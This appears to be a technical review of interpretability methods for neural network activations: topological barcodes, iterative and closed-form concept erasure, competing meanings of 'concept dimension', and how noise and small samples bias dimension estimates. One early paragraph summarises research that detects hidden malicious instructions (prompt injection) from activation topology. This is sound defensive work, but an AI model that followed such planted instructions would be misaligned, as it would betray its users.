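In *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024) tracked loops across layers instead of across thresholds. They recorded last-token activations for 16 sets of 500 prompts in four 32-layer models and linked each activation to its four nearest neighbours. A loop that survives many layers indicates that its prompts keep their relative positions. Early layers produced many short-lived loops, while loops that began in the middle layers tended to last longest. The prompts' relative positions changed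 again in the last two or three layers.

The main comparisons, between models and between datasets, showed a similar pattern. Even random points produce loops, so the loops are not evidence of circular concepts. Linking each of 500 points to four neighbours creates at least 1,000 links, and 499 are enough to connect them all, so there are at least 501 independent cycles before any triangles are filled. How long the loops last is more informative than their number.

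In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary inputs with inputs containing hidden malicious instructions. They studied six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. For each kind of input in each layer, they drew 64 samples of 4,096 activations. Malicious inputs typically produced fewer loops, which appeared at larger thresholds and lasted longer. In Mistral 7B, a classifier using summaries of the barcodes distinguished the two kinds of sample perfectly.

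This shows a reliable difference, but the difference may not be topological. The most informative summary was the average threshold at which pieces merged, which would also rise if the same point cloud were scaled up. An ordinary linear classifier was already 99.5 to 100 percent accurate, even though it used single activations rather than 4,096 at once.

In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models on examples of helpful answers, harmless answers or both, and compared the barcodes of 750 prompts at successive points in training. Most of the change in loops came early. As a null model, they shuffled the order of the models saved during training. Early change was more concentrated in the real order than in the shuffled average for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training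 data.

That null model tests when the barcodes changed, not whether the activations contain meaningful loops. To test the latter, they compared the clouds with random points spread equally in all directions. Single summaries, such as the variety of bar lengths for separate pieces, were not informative in this comparison, but joint changes across many summaries were. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so random points with the same covariance would be a stricter comparison.

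### How much the null model matters

The clearest example of how much this choice matters comes from scGPT, a transformer trained on gene activity. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reduced the model's vectors for 350 genes to 20 principal components and added up the lengths of all loop bars. For lung tissue, the total was significantly higher than in shuffled data in 11 of 12 layers. The shuffling permuted each coordinate separately across genes, which destroys every relationship between coordinates, including simple correlations.

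A second null model kept each gene's number of neighbours but rewired the links at random. None of the 24 tests against it was significant. Kendiukhov concludes that the loops are real but depend on which genes are neighbours. If so, the loops should have stood out in this comparison, because rewiring changes which genes are neighbours. The comparison is demanding, though, because a randomly rewired graph has few closed triangles and so tends to have many loops. The two results show that the vectors are not random, but they give little reason to think that genes are arranged in cycles.

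### Rings, discs and doughnuts

For a concept in a small network, researchers can sometimes derive the topology instead of estimating it. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied networks that add two numbers $a$ and $b$ on a clock with 59 hours. Before the nonlinear function, first-layer neurons are well approximated by

$$\cos(\theta_a+\phi^L)+\cos(\theta_b+\phi^R), \qquad \theta_a = \frac{2\pi f a}{59}$$

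where $f$ is a whole number shared by a group of neurons, $\theta_b$ is defined in the same way, and the two phases $\phi$ vary between neurons. If the phases within each neuron are equal, the sum can be rewritten as

$$\cos\phi\,(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b)-\sin\phi\,(\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b)$$

so the whole group depends on only two numbers, the ones in brackets, and its activations fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the group needs all four sines and cosines, and its activations form a torus. In example networks of three designs, two principal components explained more than 99 percent of the variance, as expected for a disc. In a fourth design, which passes the vectors for $a$ and $b$ on side by side instead of combining them, four components explained about 25 percent each, as expected for a torus.

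The formula is stronger evidence for a torus than Betti numbers could be. *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?* (2025) points out that two circles and a hollow sphere joined at a point have one piece, two loops and one void, just as a torus does. The paper distinguishes the shapes using the *cup product*, an operation that detects whether the two loops combine to form the surface around the void, as they do on a torus.

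A barcode also cannot show which concept a loop represents. One solution is to turn a long-lived loop into a *circular coordinate*, which assigns an angle to every activation, and compare this angle with known variables. *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data* (2026) automates the comparison and tests it on artificial data, molecular simulations and recordings of brain cells that track head direction. The method needs a strong loop signal and takes too much computation to use on very large point clouds.

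## How many directions does one concept occupy?

Topology describes the shape of a concept's representation, but not how many directions it occupies in activation space. Researchers can estimate this number by deleting the concept one direction at a time and counting the deletions. Some have concluded from such counts that certain concepts occupy dozens of directions, although removing a single direction can hide the same kind of concept from linear probes.

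### Removing one direction at a time

The best-known counting method is *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced to remove information such as gender. It has three steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept.
2. Remove the probe's direction from every activation.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common value.

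Ravfogel and colleagues applied iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a linear probe and removes the direction it uses, to word vectors for the 7,500 words most associated with men and the 7,500 most associated with women. Probe accuracy in telling the two groups apart fell from 100 percent to 49.3 percent, about chance, after 35 rounds. They concluded that gender spans "dozens to hundreds" of perpendicular directions.

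### Why one direction can be enough

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear probes learn nothing about a concept exactly when the average activation is the same for all its values. One half of the proof uses the fact that probes are usually trained with a convex loss, for which the average loss over a group of inputs is at least the loss at the group's average score. Group the inputs by their concept value. A linear probe gives an activation $h$ the score $b + w^\top h$, so if every group has the same average activation, every group also has the same average score. The probe then cannot beat a constant guess.

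For a concept with two values, let $\delta$ be the difference between the two average activations. A linear edit $P$ makes the averages equal exactly when $P\delta = 0$, so removing the single direction $\delta$ is enough for any binary concept in any network. A concept with $k$ values requires removing at most $k-1$ directions.

*Mean projection* removes an activation's whole component along $\delta$. LEACE also moves each activation along $\delta$, but by a different amount. With $\mu$ as the mean and $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix of the activations, its formula for a binary concept is

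$$\tilde h = h - \frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

The amount LEACE removes from an activation is proportional to the best linear prediction of the concept from that activation. Of all the linear edits that make the averages equal, LEACE changes the activations least on average.

INLP removes the probe's weight vector $w$ instead of $\delta$. For a probe trained by least squares, $w$ is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which usually points in a different direction from $\delta$ when the coordinates are correlated. Removing $w$ therefore leaves a difference between the averages, as it did for gender in BERT, so INLP needs another round. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that one mean projection hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, with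 less change to the nearest neighbours of other words.

The gap is larger for concepts with many values. To erase 18 part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, from BERT, Belrose and colleagues ran INLP for 20 rounds. This removed 360 dimensions and still left probes above chance, while LEACE removed only 17. Erasing the tags hurt the model's predictions most at layer 6 with INLP but at layer 11 with LEACE, which suggests different places where BERT uses them. With INLP, it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from losing the tags and how much from losing hundreds of dimensions.

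A third method, RLACE, searches for the direction to remove. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it as a game between a linear probe and an edit of limited rank. In symbols,

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta^\top P h,\, z)\big]$$

where $\theta$ contains the probe's weights, $z$ is the concept's value, $\ell$ is the loss, and $P$ ranges over projections that remove a fixed number of directions. Training alternates between improving the probe and changing the projection to make the probe fail.

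The guarantee for equal averages covers convex losses, but not every measure of a probe's performance. Suppose a probe scores every input in one group 0, and scores two-thirds of the inputs in the other group 1 and the rest −2. Both groups average 0, but a cut-off at 0.5 classifies all of the first group and two-thirds of the second correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The AUC in this example is 0.67, compared with 0.5 for chance.

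### Dozens of directions in video models

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of INLP to two families of video models, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. The concepts tested include whether a video shows something physically impossible, such as an object that vanishes or a cube that turns into a cone, and the direction in which a simulated ball rolls. Probes for the angle $\theta$ of the ball's motion predict both $\sin\theta$ and $\cos\theta$, so each round removes two dimensions.

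About a third of the way through the network, where both concepts become readable, telling possible from impossible videos took about 20 directions. Reading motion direction took 40 to 50, rising to as many as 80 near the output. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the models distribute motion over many dimensions rather than storing it in a few compact variables, as a physics simulator would.

Their own counts vary with the details of the method. The figures of 40 to 80 come from stopping when a probe's $R^2$ falls below 0.3. An appendix uses a threshold of 0.1 and lists 136 dimensions (68 rounds) for motion direction in layer 8 of the large V-JEPA 2 model. In a separate experiment on 240 videos, $R^2$ fell below 0.1 at that layer after only 25 rounds. The appendix also lists exactly 400 dimensions for each of the last four layers, which suggests that the procedure hit a preset maximum.

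The researchers then tried to change the motion direction that a probe predicts from the activations. Using all the probe directions at layer 8, they came within 0.5 degrees of the target angle. Using only one, they missed by more than 80 degrees, close to the 90 degrees expected by chance. If the same probes measured the outcome, the 0.5-degree error is weaker evidence of success than it appears, because the method chooses the new activation so that all those probes predict the target.

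A stricter test used a new probe, trained on 103 other videos, to measure the effect of steering. The goal was to steer balls rolling in eight directions towards 90 degrees. The average error was 82.9 degrees without steering. Steering with one to five of the original probes left it above 50 degrees, and steering with 20 reduced it to 11.9. The steering therefore had an effect that an independent probe could detect, but the test did not measure whether the model's own predictions about the ball changed.

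### One direction or more than 32?

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied two erasure methods to one concept and got very different results. They gave language models correct and incorrect answers to questions about common misconceptions, and trained probes to tell which were correct. The table shows the AUC of such probes before and after erasure.

| Model | Before | One RLACE direction removed | 32 rounds of INLP |
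|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

Correctness would occupy more than 32 directions by the reasoning of the video study, but only one by the RLACE result. Cho and colleagues point out that RLACE's success cannot establish that correctness occupies one direction, since removing one direction is always enough in theory to erase a binary concept. Removing one would also be enough if the mechanism used eight dimensions.

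They therefore estimated the dimension in two other ways. Partial least squares finds the directions along which activations vary most closely with the labels. Across eleven models, probes worked best with two to eight such directions and got worse when more were added. In GPT-2, the AUC fell from 0.76 with three directions to 0.62 with 32. With the available data, the extra directions therefore added more noise than signal, but they could still contain some information about correctness.

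The other method was *distributed alignment search*, which learns a $k$-dimensional subspace such that swapping its contents between a correct and an incorrect answer flips a prediction. Performance peaked at one to five dimensions in the five models tested, and Cho and colleagues conclude that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect. The evidence for this limit is weaker than it sounds, because the swaps used stored activations and had to flip a classifier's prediction, not the language model's output. Performance also hardly depended on $k$. In Qwen2-7B, for example, the AUC rose from 0.909 with one dimension to a peak of 0.916 with three.

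### Five quantities with the same name

Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, trace such disagreements to the use of "dimension" for at least five quantities. They compare them in an example with two independent, normally distributed variables, $S$ and $N$, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The concept is whether $S$ is positive, and $N$ is irrelevant. The activation has two coordinates:

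$$X = (S + aN,\ N)$$

The number $a$ sets how much of $N$ is mixed into the first coordinate. Changing $a$ loses no information, since subtracting $a$ times the second coordinate from the first always recovers $S$.

| Quantity | What it counts | $a=0$ | $a=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating dimension | Hidden variables that determine the concept's value | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient linear dimension | Fewest linear coordinates that hold all the activation's information about the concept | 1 | 1 |
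| Cross-covariance rank | Independent directions in which the averages for different values differ | 1 | 1 |
| Linear guarding rank | Lowest rank of a linear edit that hides the concept from a stated class of probes | 1 | 1 |
| Iterative erasure count | Rounds until a new probe fails | 1 | 2 |

With $a=0$, the activation is $(S, N)$. The probe's direction is $(1,0)$, and removing it leaves only $N$, so the count is one.

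With $a=1$, the activation is $(S+N, N)$. The best linear probe has weights proportional to $(1,-1)$, because $(S+N)-N = S$. Removing this direction leaves the perpendicular one, $(1,1)$, along which the activation is proportional to

$$(S+N)+N = S+2N$$

This coordinate still has a correlation of $1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.45$ with $S$, so a second probe can use it. Removing this coordinate as well leaves nothing for a probe to use, so the count is two.

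One suitable edit would have been enough. The average activations for positive and negative $S$ differ only in the first coordinate, so mean projection sets that coordinate to zero and leaves $(0, N)$, which contains no information about $S$. LEACE subtracts $S$ from the first coordinate and leaves $(N, N)$. Both edits have rank one, but LEACE preserves more of the original activation.

The count is two for every nonzero $a$, provided the procedure detects any remaining signal, however weak. The second probe explains about 13 percent of the variance in the label at $a=1$ but only 0.6 percent at $a=0.1$, so a practical stopping rule would often give a count of one. Errors can be much larger in larger spaces. Jin and colleagues also constructed an eight-dimensional example in which two hidden variables determine the target. Removing one direction at a time gave a count of two in rotated coordinates,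 but a count of eight, the whole space, under all 200 random maps that stretched some directions at least three times as much as others.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used conceptors to measure coverage, which is how well a set of directions reproduces differences between examples. Coverage is not one of the five quantities. A concept with a guarding rank of one can still need twenty directions to reproduce those differences well.

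### When the count does not depend on coordinates

A count becomes independent of the coordinates if the rule for removing a direction changes along with them. Let $G$ be a matrix that assigns a squared length $w^\top Gw > 0$ to every nonzero vector of probe weights. For centred activations, one can remove a probe's direction by

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{w^\top h}{w^\top G w}\,Gw$$

Setting $G$ to the identity matrix gives the ordinary removal used in INLP. If new coordinates replace $h$ with $Bh$, where $B$ is invertible, then $G$ must become $BGB^\top$. Jin and colleagues prove that under this rule the edited activations in the new coordinates are $B$ times those in the old ones at every step, so the probe scores and the count are the same. The theorem also requires the probes to match, so any penalty on their weights has to change in the same way. Ordinary INLP satisfies the rule when $B$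 is a rotation, because $BB^\top$ is then the identity, but not when $B$ stretches or shears the space.

The covariance matrix follows the rule because the covariance of $Bh$ is $B\Sigma B^\top$. But if $G=\Sigma$ and the probe uses least squares, then $Gw$ is proportional to $\delta$ and the removal formula becomes LEACE. The count is then one for every binary concept that a linear probe can read. It no longer depends on the coordinates, but it is also uninformative about the network, because it is determined by the number of values the concept takes.

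One can also defend using the network's own coordinates. For example, transformers rescale activations by their ordinary length, which rotations preserve and shears do not. Jin and colleagues accept that researchers may want to study this geometry, as long as they say so. Even in these coordinates, the number of directions counted would depend on the probe, its penalty and the stopping rule.

### What survives of the video result

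Jin and colleagues tested the published video procedure on artificial activations of known dimension. They set $S = (\sin\theta, \cos\theta)$, added two noise coordinates $N$, and mixed them as before to get four-coordinate activations. With 4,000 examples and $a=0$, the procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs, correctly indicating two dimensions. With $a=1$, it took at least three rounds in every run and 5.75 on average, even though they capped each run at eight. At two dimensions per round, this average would imply 11.5 dimensions in a four-dimensional space. The procedure does not force new probe weights to be perpendicular to the directions already removed, so some rounds partly repeat earlier ones.

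They also tested real V-JEPA 2 activations from still images in which a hand either touches an object or does not. Before any removal, a probe's AUC was 0.82 both in the original coordinates and after invertible maps that stretched some directions up to ten times as much as others. After ten removals, a newly trained probe reached 0.67 in the original coordinates but averaged 0.78 after the maps. The mapped AUC was higher in all 25 comparisons, although the images and the information in the activations were identical. These tests show that the method can inflate a count of directions, but they did not use the rolling-ball videos, so they do not measure how much it inflated the count for motion direction.

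Joseph and colleagues' evidence about where motion direction becomes readable does not depend on how many directions the concept occupies. Their finding that middle-layer neurons prefer different directions of motion and together cover the full circle does not depend on it either. Jin and colleagues also accept the held-out steering test as evidence about a particular subspace in the model's own coordinates.

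But the steering test does not show that motion direction needs dozens of dimensions either. Let $z = (\sin\theta, \cos\theta)$, let $\hat z(h)$ be an accurate linear probe's reading of $z$, and let $z^*$ be the target. The matrix $M$ has two columns, which record how much each coordinate of the activation changes on average with $\sin\theta$ and $\cos\theta$. Consider the edit

$$\tilde h = h + M\big(z^*-\hat z(h)\big)$$

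Any other accurate linear probe must respond to changes along $M$ in nearly the same way as to real changes in $z$, so this rank-two edit should move its reading close to the target. Joseph and colleagues instead steered along probe weights, which generally point in other directions, for the same reason that $w$ differs from $\delta$. But they also found that changing only the plane of the neurons' ring was ineffective. Those neurons belong to MLP blocks, whose output is only one part of the residual stream, and the rest may still have represented the original direction.

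### What linear probes miss

All the counts so far cover only information that a linear probe can use. Suppose one coordinate is always 0 for one value of a concept, and is −1 or 1 equally often for the other. The averages are equal, so a linear probe learns nothing and the erasure count is zero, even though the square of the coordinate identifies the concept's value exactly.

Real activations contain such information too. Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender directions over 35 rounds, which reduced a linear probe's accuracy to chance, but a small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85 percent accuracy.

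Nonlinear erasure methods try to remove this remainder. *Shielded Representations* (2023) trains a nonlinear probe and moves each activation to the boundary where the probe scores the two values equally. Because the boundary is curved, different activations move in different directions. These edits need not reduce the rank of the activations, so there may be no fixed set of removed directions to count.

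Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, add a restriction meant to protect other information. They assume that natural activations lie near a manifold and that edits should stay close to it. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a small nonlinear network to predict the concept, and calculate the direction in which its prediction changes fastest at each activation.
2. Find the nearest natural activations and use PCA to estimate the directions in which they vary. The number of directions to keep can come from a TwoNN estimate.
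3. Keep only the part of the first direction that lies within these local directions, and take a step no longer than a set fraction of the distance to the neighbours.
4. Repeat, retraining the network every eight rounds.

The tests covered three concepts in each of 13 language models, and 40 attributes of face images. *Leakage* is the accuracy of a newly trained nonlinear probe minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. For the language models, the next table shows the average leakage, in percentage points, among edits that lowered the accuracy for a second concept by at most one point.

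| First method | Alone | Followed by MANCE |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 19.1 | 1.5 |
| INLP | 15.2 | 1.8 |
| *Shielded Representations* | 11.5 | 1.6 |

LEACE leaves behind some differences between the values of the concept, including how widely the activations spread for each value. With up to three points of damage allowed, also removing the two directions where the spreads differ most reduced the leakage from 18.6 to 8.9 points. Adding MANCE reduced it to about zero.

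Avitan and colleagues attribute the improvement to staying near the manifold, because a version without the local directions left 6 to 10 points of leakage. But that version also replaced the individual limits on step length with one fixed setting for all activations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of staying near the manifold. The number of local directions estimates the dimension of the surface on which all natural activations lie, not the number of directions the concept occupies.

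Information about a concept can also remain when measured leakage is zero. Avitan and colleagues erased gender from short biographies, with profession as the second concept. With up to five points of damage allowed, the nonlinear probe's accuracy on gender fell to chance in 12 of 13 models. But gender and profession are strongly correlated in these data, so if a probe can still identify most nurses, another should be able to guess their gender better than chance. The probe that measured leakage probably missed some remaining information about gender. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold for a fixed type of probe and are not a guarantee. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear probe without damaging other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, an activation could contain the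 concept in encrypted form.

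## How do noise and small samples change these measurements?

Running the same prompt through the same language model twice gives identical activations apart from rounding, so they contain no measurement error in the usual sense. Noise here means variation unrelated to the concept under study, such as differences in topic between sentences about Monday, or random numbers that researchers add on purpose. Noise can enter in three places, and a small sample causes errors even without noise.

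| Source | What it changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the inputs | The activations, after the network has reshaped the noise | The weights |
| Noise in the activations | The points at that layer, and later layers if the run continues | The weights and all earlier layers |
| Noise in the training data | The weights, and through them every activation | The inputs used for testing |
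| A small sample | Only the estimate | The network and its activations |

Equal noise in every pixel doesn't produce equal noise in every neuron. If $J$ is the Jacobian from the input to a layer's activations, small noise with variance $s$ in every input coordinate becomes activation noise with covariance of about $sJJ^{\top}$. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, subtracted an image classifier's activations for corrupted images from those for clean ones and counted how many principal components explained 95 percent of the variance in the differences. This number was higher for the differences than for the clean activations, and in early layers it was higher still when the images were changed to fool the classifier.

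Such a count doesn't reveal whether the noise overlaps with the directions the network uses. *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces* (2026) separates the two cases by splitting each change $\Delta$ into a part inside the classifier's signal subspace and a part outside it:

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 = \lVert\Pi\Delta\rVert^2 + \lVert(I-\Pi)\Delta\rVert^2$$

where $\Pi$ projects onto the subspace.

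### Equal noise in every coordinate

Suppose independent noise with variance $s$ affects each of $D$ coordinates. It adds $s$ to the variance in every direction, so each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ becomes $\lambda_i+s$ and the participation ratio becomes

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i + Ds\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2 + 2s\sum_i\lambda_i + Ds^2}$$

A concept with variance 1 in each of two directions, in a 4,096-dimensional space, has a participation ratio of 2 without noise. If noise adds variance $s = 0.001$ to every coordinate, the numerator is $(2+4.096)^2 = 37.2$ and the denominator is 2.008, so the ratio rises to 18.5. With $s = 0.01$, it rises to 753. Even noise with a variance of only 0.001 per coordinate adds up to about twice the concept's total variance over 4,096 coordinates.

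The other measures of global dimension react to the same noise very differently.

| Measure | No noise | $s = 0.001$ | $s = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 2 | 6.1 | 42.5 |
| Participation ratio | 2 | 18.5 | 753 |
| Effective rank, variance | 2 | 630 | 3,458 |
| 90 percent threshold | 2 | 3,487 | 3,667 |

A variance threshold is the worst choice here, because noise now accounts for most of the variance and the count has to include nearly all of it. If the noise level $s$ is known, subtracting it from every eigenvalue corrects for the noise, at least when the sample is large enough to estimate the eigenvalues well.

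Noise concentrated in one direction instead lowers the participation ratio. If differences in sentence length add a third direction with a variance of 100, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.04. A low value can therefore mean that something unrelated to the concept dominates the variance.

### Small samples lower the participation ratio

Too few inputs make the participation ratio too low. For $P$ inputs, $Q$ neurons and a true value $\gamma$, Chun and colleagues derived the approximation

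$$\frac{1}{\text{estimate}} \approx \frac1P + \frac1Q + \frac1\gamma$$

It assumes that activations have similar lengths, neurons have similar overall strength, and all three numbers are large. With 4,096 neurons and a true value of 50, it predicts these estimates.

| Inputs | 25 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 17 | 25 | 33 | 45 | 49 |

The $1/Q$ term applies when the recorded neurons are a sample from a larger population, as in brain recordings. If the 4,096 neurons of a layer are the whole population of interest, the term drops out, but this makes little difference here.

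Solving the formula for $\gamma$ works badly when the true value is much larger than the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, true values of 1,000 and 2,000 give estimates of 89 and 93, a difference that sampling error could easily hide.

Noise raises the estimated participation ratio and small samples lower it, but the two errors need not cancel. In the two-dimensional example with $s = 0.01$, a sample of 100 activations would give a participation ratio of about 88, far below the noisy population's 753 but far above the concept's 2.

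### How the correction works

The cause of the sampling bias is easiest to see in another form of the participation ratio. For centred activations $h$ and $h'$ of two independently chosen inputs,

$$\gamma = \frac{\left(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h\rVert^2\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}\left[(h\cdot h')^2\right]}$$

The usual calculation averages the denominator over all $P^2$ pairs in the sample, including the $P$ pairs that match each input with itself. The dot product of an activation with itself is its squared length, which is usually much larger than its dot product with a different activation. If all activations have length $\ell$, the $P$ self-pairs add about $\ell^4/P$ to the denominator. Dividing by the numerator, $\ell^4$, gives the $1/P$ in the formula above.

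Chun and colleagues leave out every term that repeats an input or a neuron where there should be two different ones. Centring the data requires similar averages over three and four different inputs, so the method needs at least four inputs. The numerator and denominator are then correct on average, but their ratio still has a small bias, usually negligible compared with the one removed.

A second recording of the same inputs can also remove the effect of noise. If the recordings are $h+e_1$ and $h+e_2$, the squared length of either one is too large by $Ds$ on average. Their dot product equals $\lVert h\rVert^2$ on average, because the errors are independent and have mean zero. Chun and colleagues therefore take the two factors of each product from different recordings.

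The method fails if the errors in the two recordings are correlated, for example because of slow drift in an instrument. Chun and colleagues suggest averaging over more recordings, but this helps only if the errors are less correlated in some pairs of recordings than in others. Running a prompt through a language model twice would produce the same activation, so it would remove no noise. Two differently worded sentences for each weekday might serve as two recordings, but any effect they share would remain.

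### Tests of the correction

Chun and colleagues first generated artificial data with a true dimension of 50 and noise with variance 0.2. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. With 200 inputs and 100 neurons, the formula predicts an uncorrected estimate of about 29. In the model as they describe it, the signal at each neuron has a variance of 50, so the noise variance is only 0.4 percent of the signal variance. The test is therefore a much stronger check of the correction for sampling than of the correction for noise.

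They then used four sets of brain recordings from mice, macaques and people looking at natural images. The true dimension is unknown, so they drew subsets of the images and neurons and checked how the estimates changed. The corrected estimate stayed nearly constant, while the uncorrected one depended on the number of images and neurons. This is good evidence that the correction removes the dependence on sample size, but a stable estimate could still be wrong for other reasons.

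The language-model test used Llama 3's activations at the last token of 483 sentences, each in nine languages. All 4,096 neurons were available, and correcting for the choice of sentences alone worked as well as the full correction. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected estimate was much too low but followed roughly the right pattern across layers. The corrected estimate also showed finer differences between layers. Comparisons between layers may therefore still hold with a small sample, even when the estimates themselves are inaccurate.

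### Why noise inflates TwoNN

As the discussion of barcodes showed, independent noise adds about the same amount to every squared distance, which pushes the ratio that TwoNN uses towards one. Capelli (2026), in *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates*, worked out the consequence for noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $D$ coordinates. If $r$ is the distance without noise, the measured distance $\tilde r$ satisfies

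$$\tilde r^2 \approx r^2 + 2D\sigma^2$$

When $r$ grows by 1 percent, $\tilde r$ grows by only $r^2/\tilde r^2$ percent. The number of points inside the ball still grows by about $d$ percent, so it seems to grow faster with distance than it does. The estimate becomes

$$\hat d \approx d\left(1+\frac{2D\sigma^2}{r^2}\right)$$

For example, suppose a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1 and 2 in 4,096 dimensions, and the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation $\sigma = 0.031$. The noise adds about 8 to each squared distance, so the measured distances are 3 and 3.46, and the dimension estimate from this point alone rises from 1.4 to 7. The noise per coordinate is 3 percent of the distance to the nearest neighbour, but across all coordinates it moves each point by about 2.

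More data makes this error worse because neighbouring points are closer together while the noise stays the same. Capelli scattered points evenly in a five-dimensional cube, placed the cube in a 100-dimensional space and added noise.

| Noise per coordinate | Estimate, 100 points | Estimate, 100,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 0.002 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.005 | 4.6 | 9.5 |
| 0.01 | 5.3 | 19.3 |

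Without noise, TwoNN underestimates the dimension, but its estimate rises toward the true value as the sample grows. Capelli applied TwoNN to simulations of a small molecule whose shape has 24 degrees of freedom, and the estimate rose from 7.6 with 100 configurations to 15.6 with 200,000. TwoNN estimates are therefore comparable only if they come from samples of the same size.

The shape of the curve over sample sizes helps to separate the error due to small samples from the error due to noise. Capelli fitted the curve with one term that shrinks as the number of points $N$ increases and one that grows as $N^{2/d}$. For the noisy cube, this recovered dimensions of 4.98 and 5.06 at the two lower noise levels. At the highest level, it gave 5.9 and fitted the data poorly, because no range of distances was free of both errors. For the molecule, which had no added noise, fits with different numbers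 of shrinking terms extrapolated to dimensions between 23.5 and 25.3.

Another remedy is to measure at larger distances, either by thinning out the sample or by comparing more distant neighbours, as Gride does. On a noisy spiral in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), noise had little effect on TwoNN once neighbours were more than about $10\sigma$ apart, while Gride favoured the correct dimension from about $3\sigma$. These thresholds are too small for large layers. By Capelli's formula, keeping the error below 10 percent requires a distance of at least $\sigma\sqrt{20D}$, which is about $8\sigma$ in three dimensions but $286\sigma$ in 4,096.

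If the noise is larger still, it determines which points are neighbours, and the formula no longer applies. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) ran into this problem in a calibration test on spheres with 500 points, 32 coordinates and noise of 0.05. TwoNN overestimated the dimension by a factor of roughly 2 to 18, giving 18.7 for a one-dimensional shape. On a circle of radius one, 500 evenly spaced points are about 0.013 apart, well below the noise in a single coordinate. The average error exceeded a preset limit of 50 percent, so the paper draws no conclusions from its dimension estimates.

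Changing the estimator may not help much. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared several estimators on a noisy ten-dimensional sphere, and all their estimates rose with the noise. The corrected participation ratio is an alternative when two recordings are available. Chun and colleagues calculated it within small balls around each point, and on artificial data it recovered the local dimension at a noise level where TwoNN's estimate was far too high.

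### Two noisy copies of one signal

Noise can also change the number of rounds needed to erase a concept. Suppose two coordinates contain the same signal $S$, which has variance 1, plus independent noise:

$$X_1 = S+e_1, \qquad X_2 = S+e_2$$

The concept is whether $S$ is positive. If the two noise variances are equal, the best linear probe gives both coordinates the same weight. Removing the probe's direction leaves $X_1-X_2 = e_1-e_2$, which contains no signal, so the count is one.

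Now let the noise variances be 1 and 4. The best probe trusts the cleaner coordinate more and has weights proportional to $(4,1)$. Removing this direction leaves the perpendicular one, $(1,-4)$, along which the activation is proportional to

$$X_1-4X_2 = -3S+e_1-4e_2$$

The variance of this remainder is $9+1+16\cdot4 = 74$, so the size of its correlation with $S$ is $3/\sqrt{74} \approx 0.35$. A second probe can use this correlation, so removing the signal with probes takes two rounds. The difference between the average activations still points along $(1,1)$, because both coordinates contain the same amount of signal. Removing that direction leaves $e_1-e_2$, where the signal cancels, so this method takes one round whatever the noise variances are. The extra round for probes has the same cause as in the shear example, but it occurs here without a change of coordinates, because one coordinate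 is noisier than the other.

The ratio of the noise variances matters more here than their size. With variances of 0.01 and 0.04, the probe's weights are the same as before, but the remainder has a correlation of 0.97 with $S$. Adding equal noise to both coordinates can lower the erasure count. If the added noise raises the variances from 1 and 4 to 11 and 14, the correlation drops to 0.05, and a practical stopping rule would probably halt erasure after one round. A lower count after adding noise therefore doesn't show that the concept has lost a dimension.

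### Small samples and erasure

Sampling error affects even the removal of the mean difference. Suppose the averages for a concept's two values are 1 apart in 4,096 dimensions, and each coordinate varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each value. With 100 activations per value, sampling error adds

$$4096\times0.1^2\times\tfrac{2}{100} \approx 0.82$$

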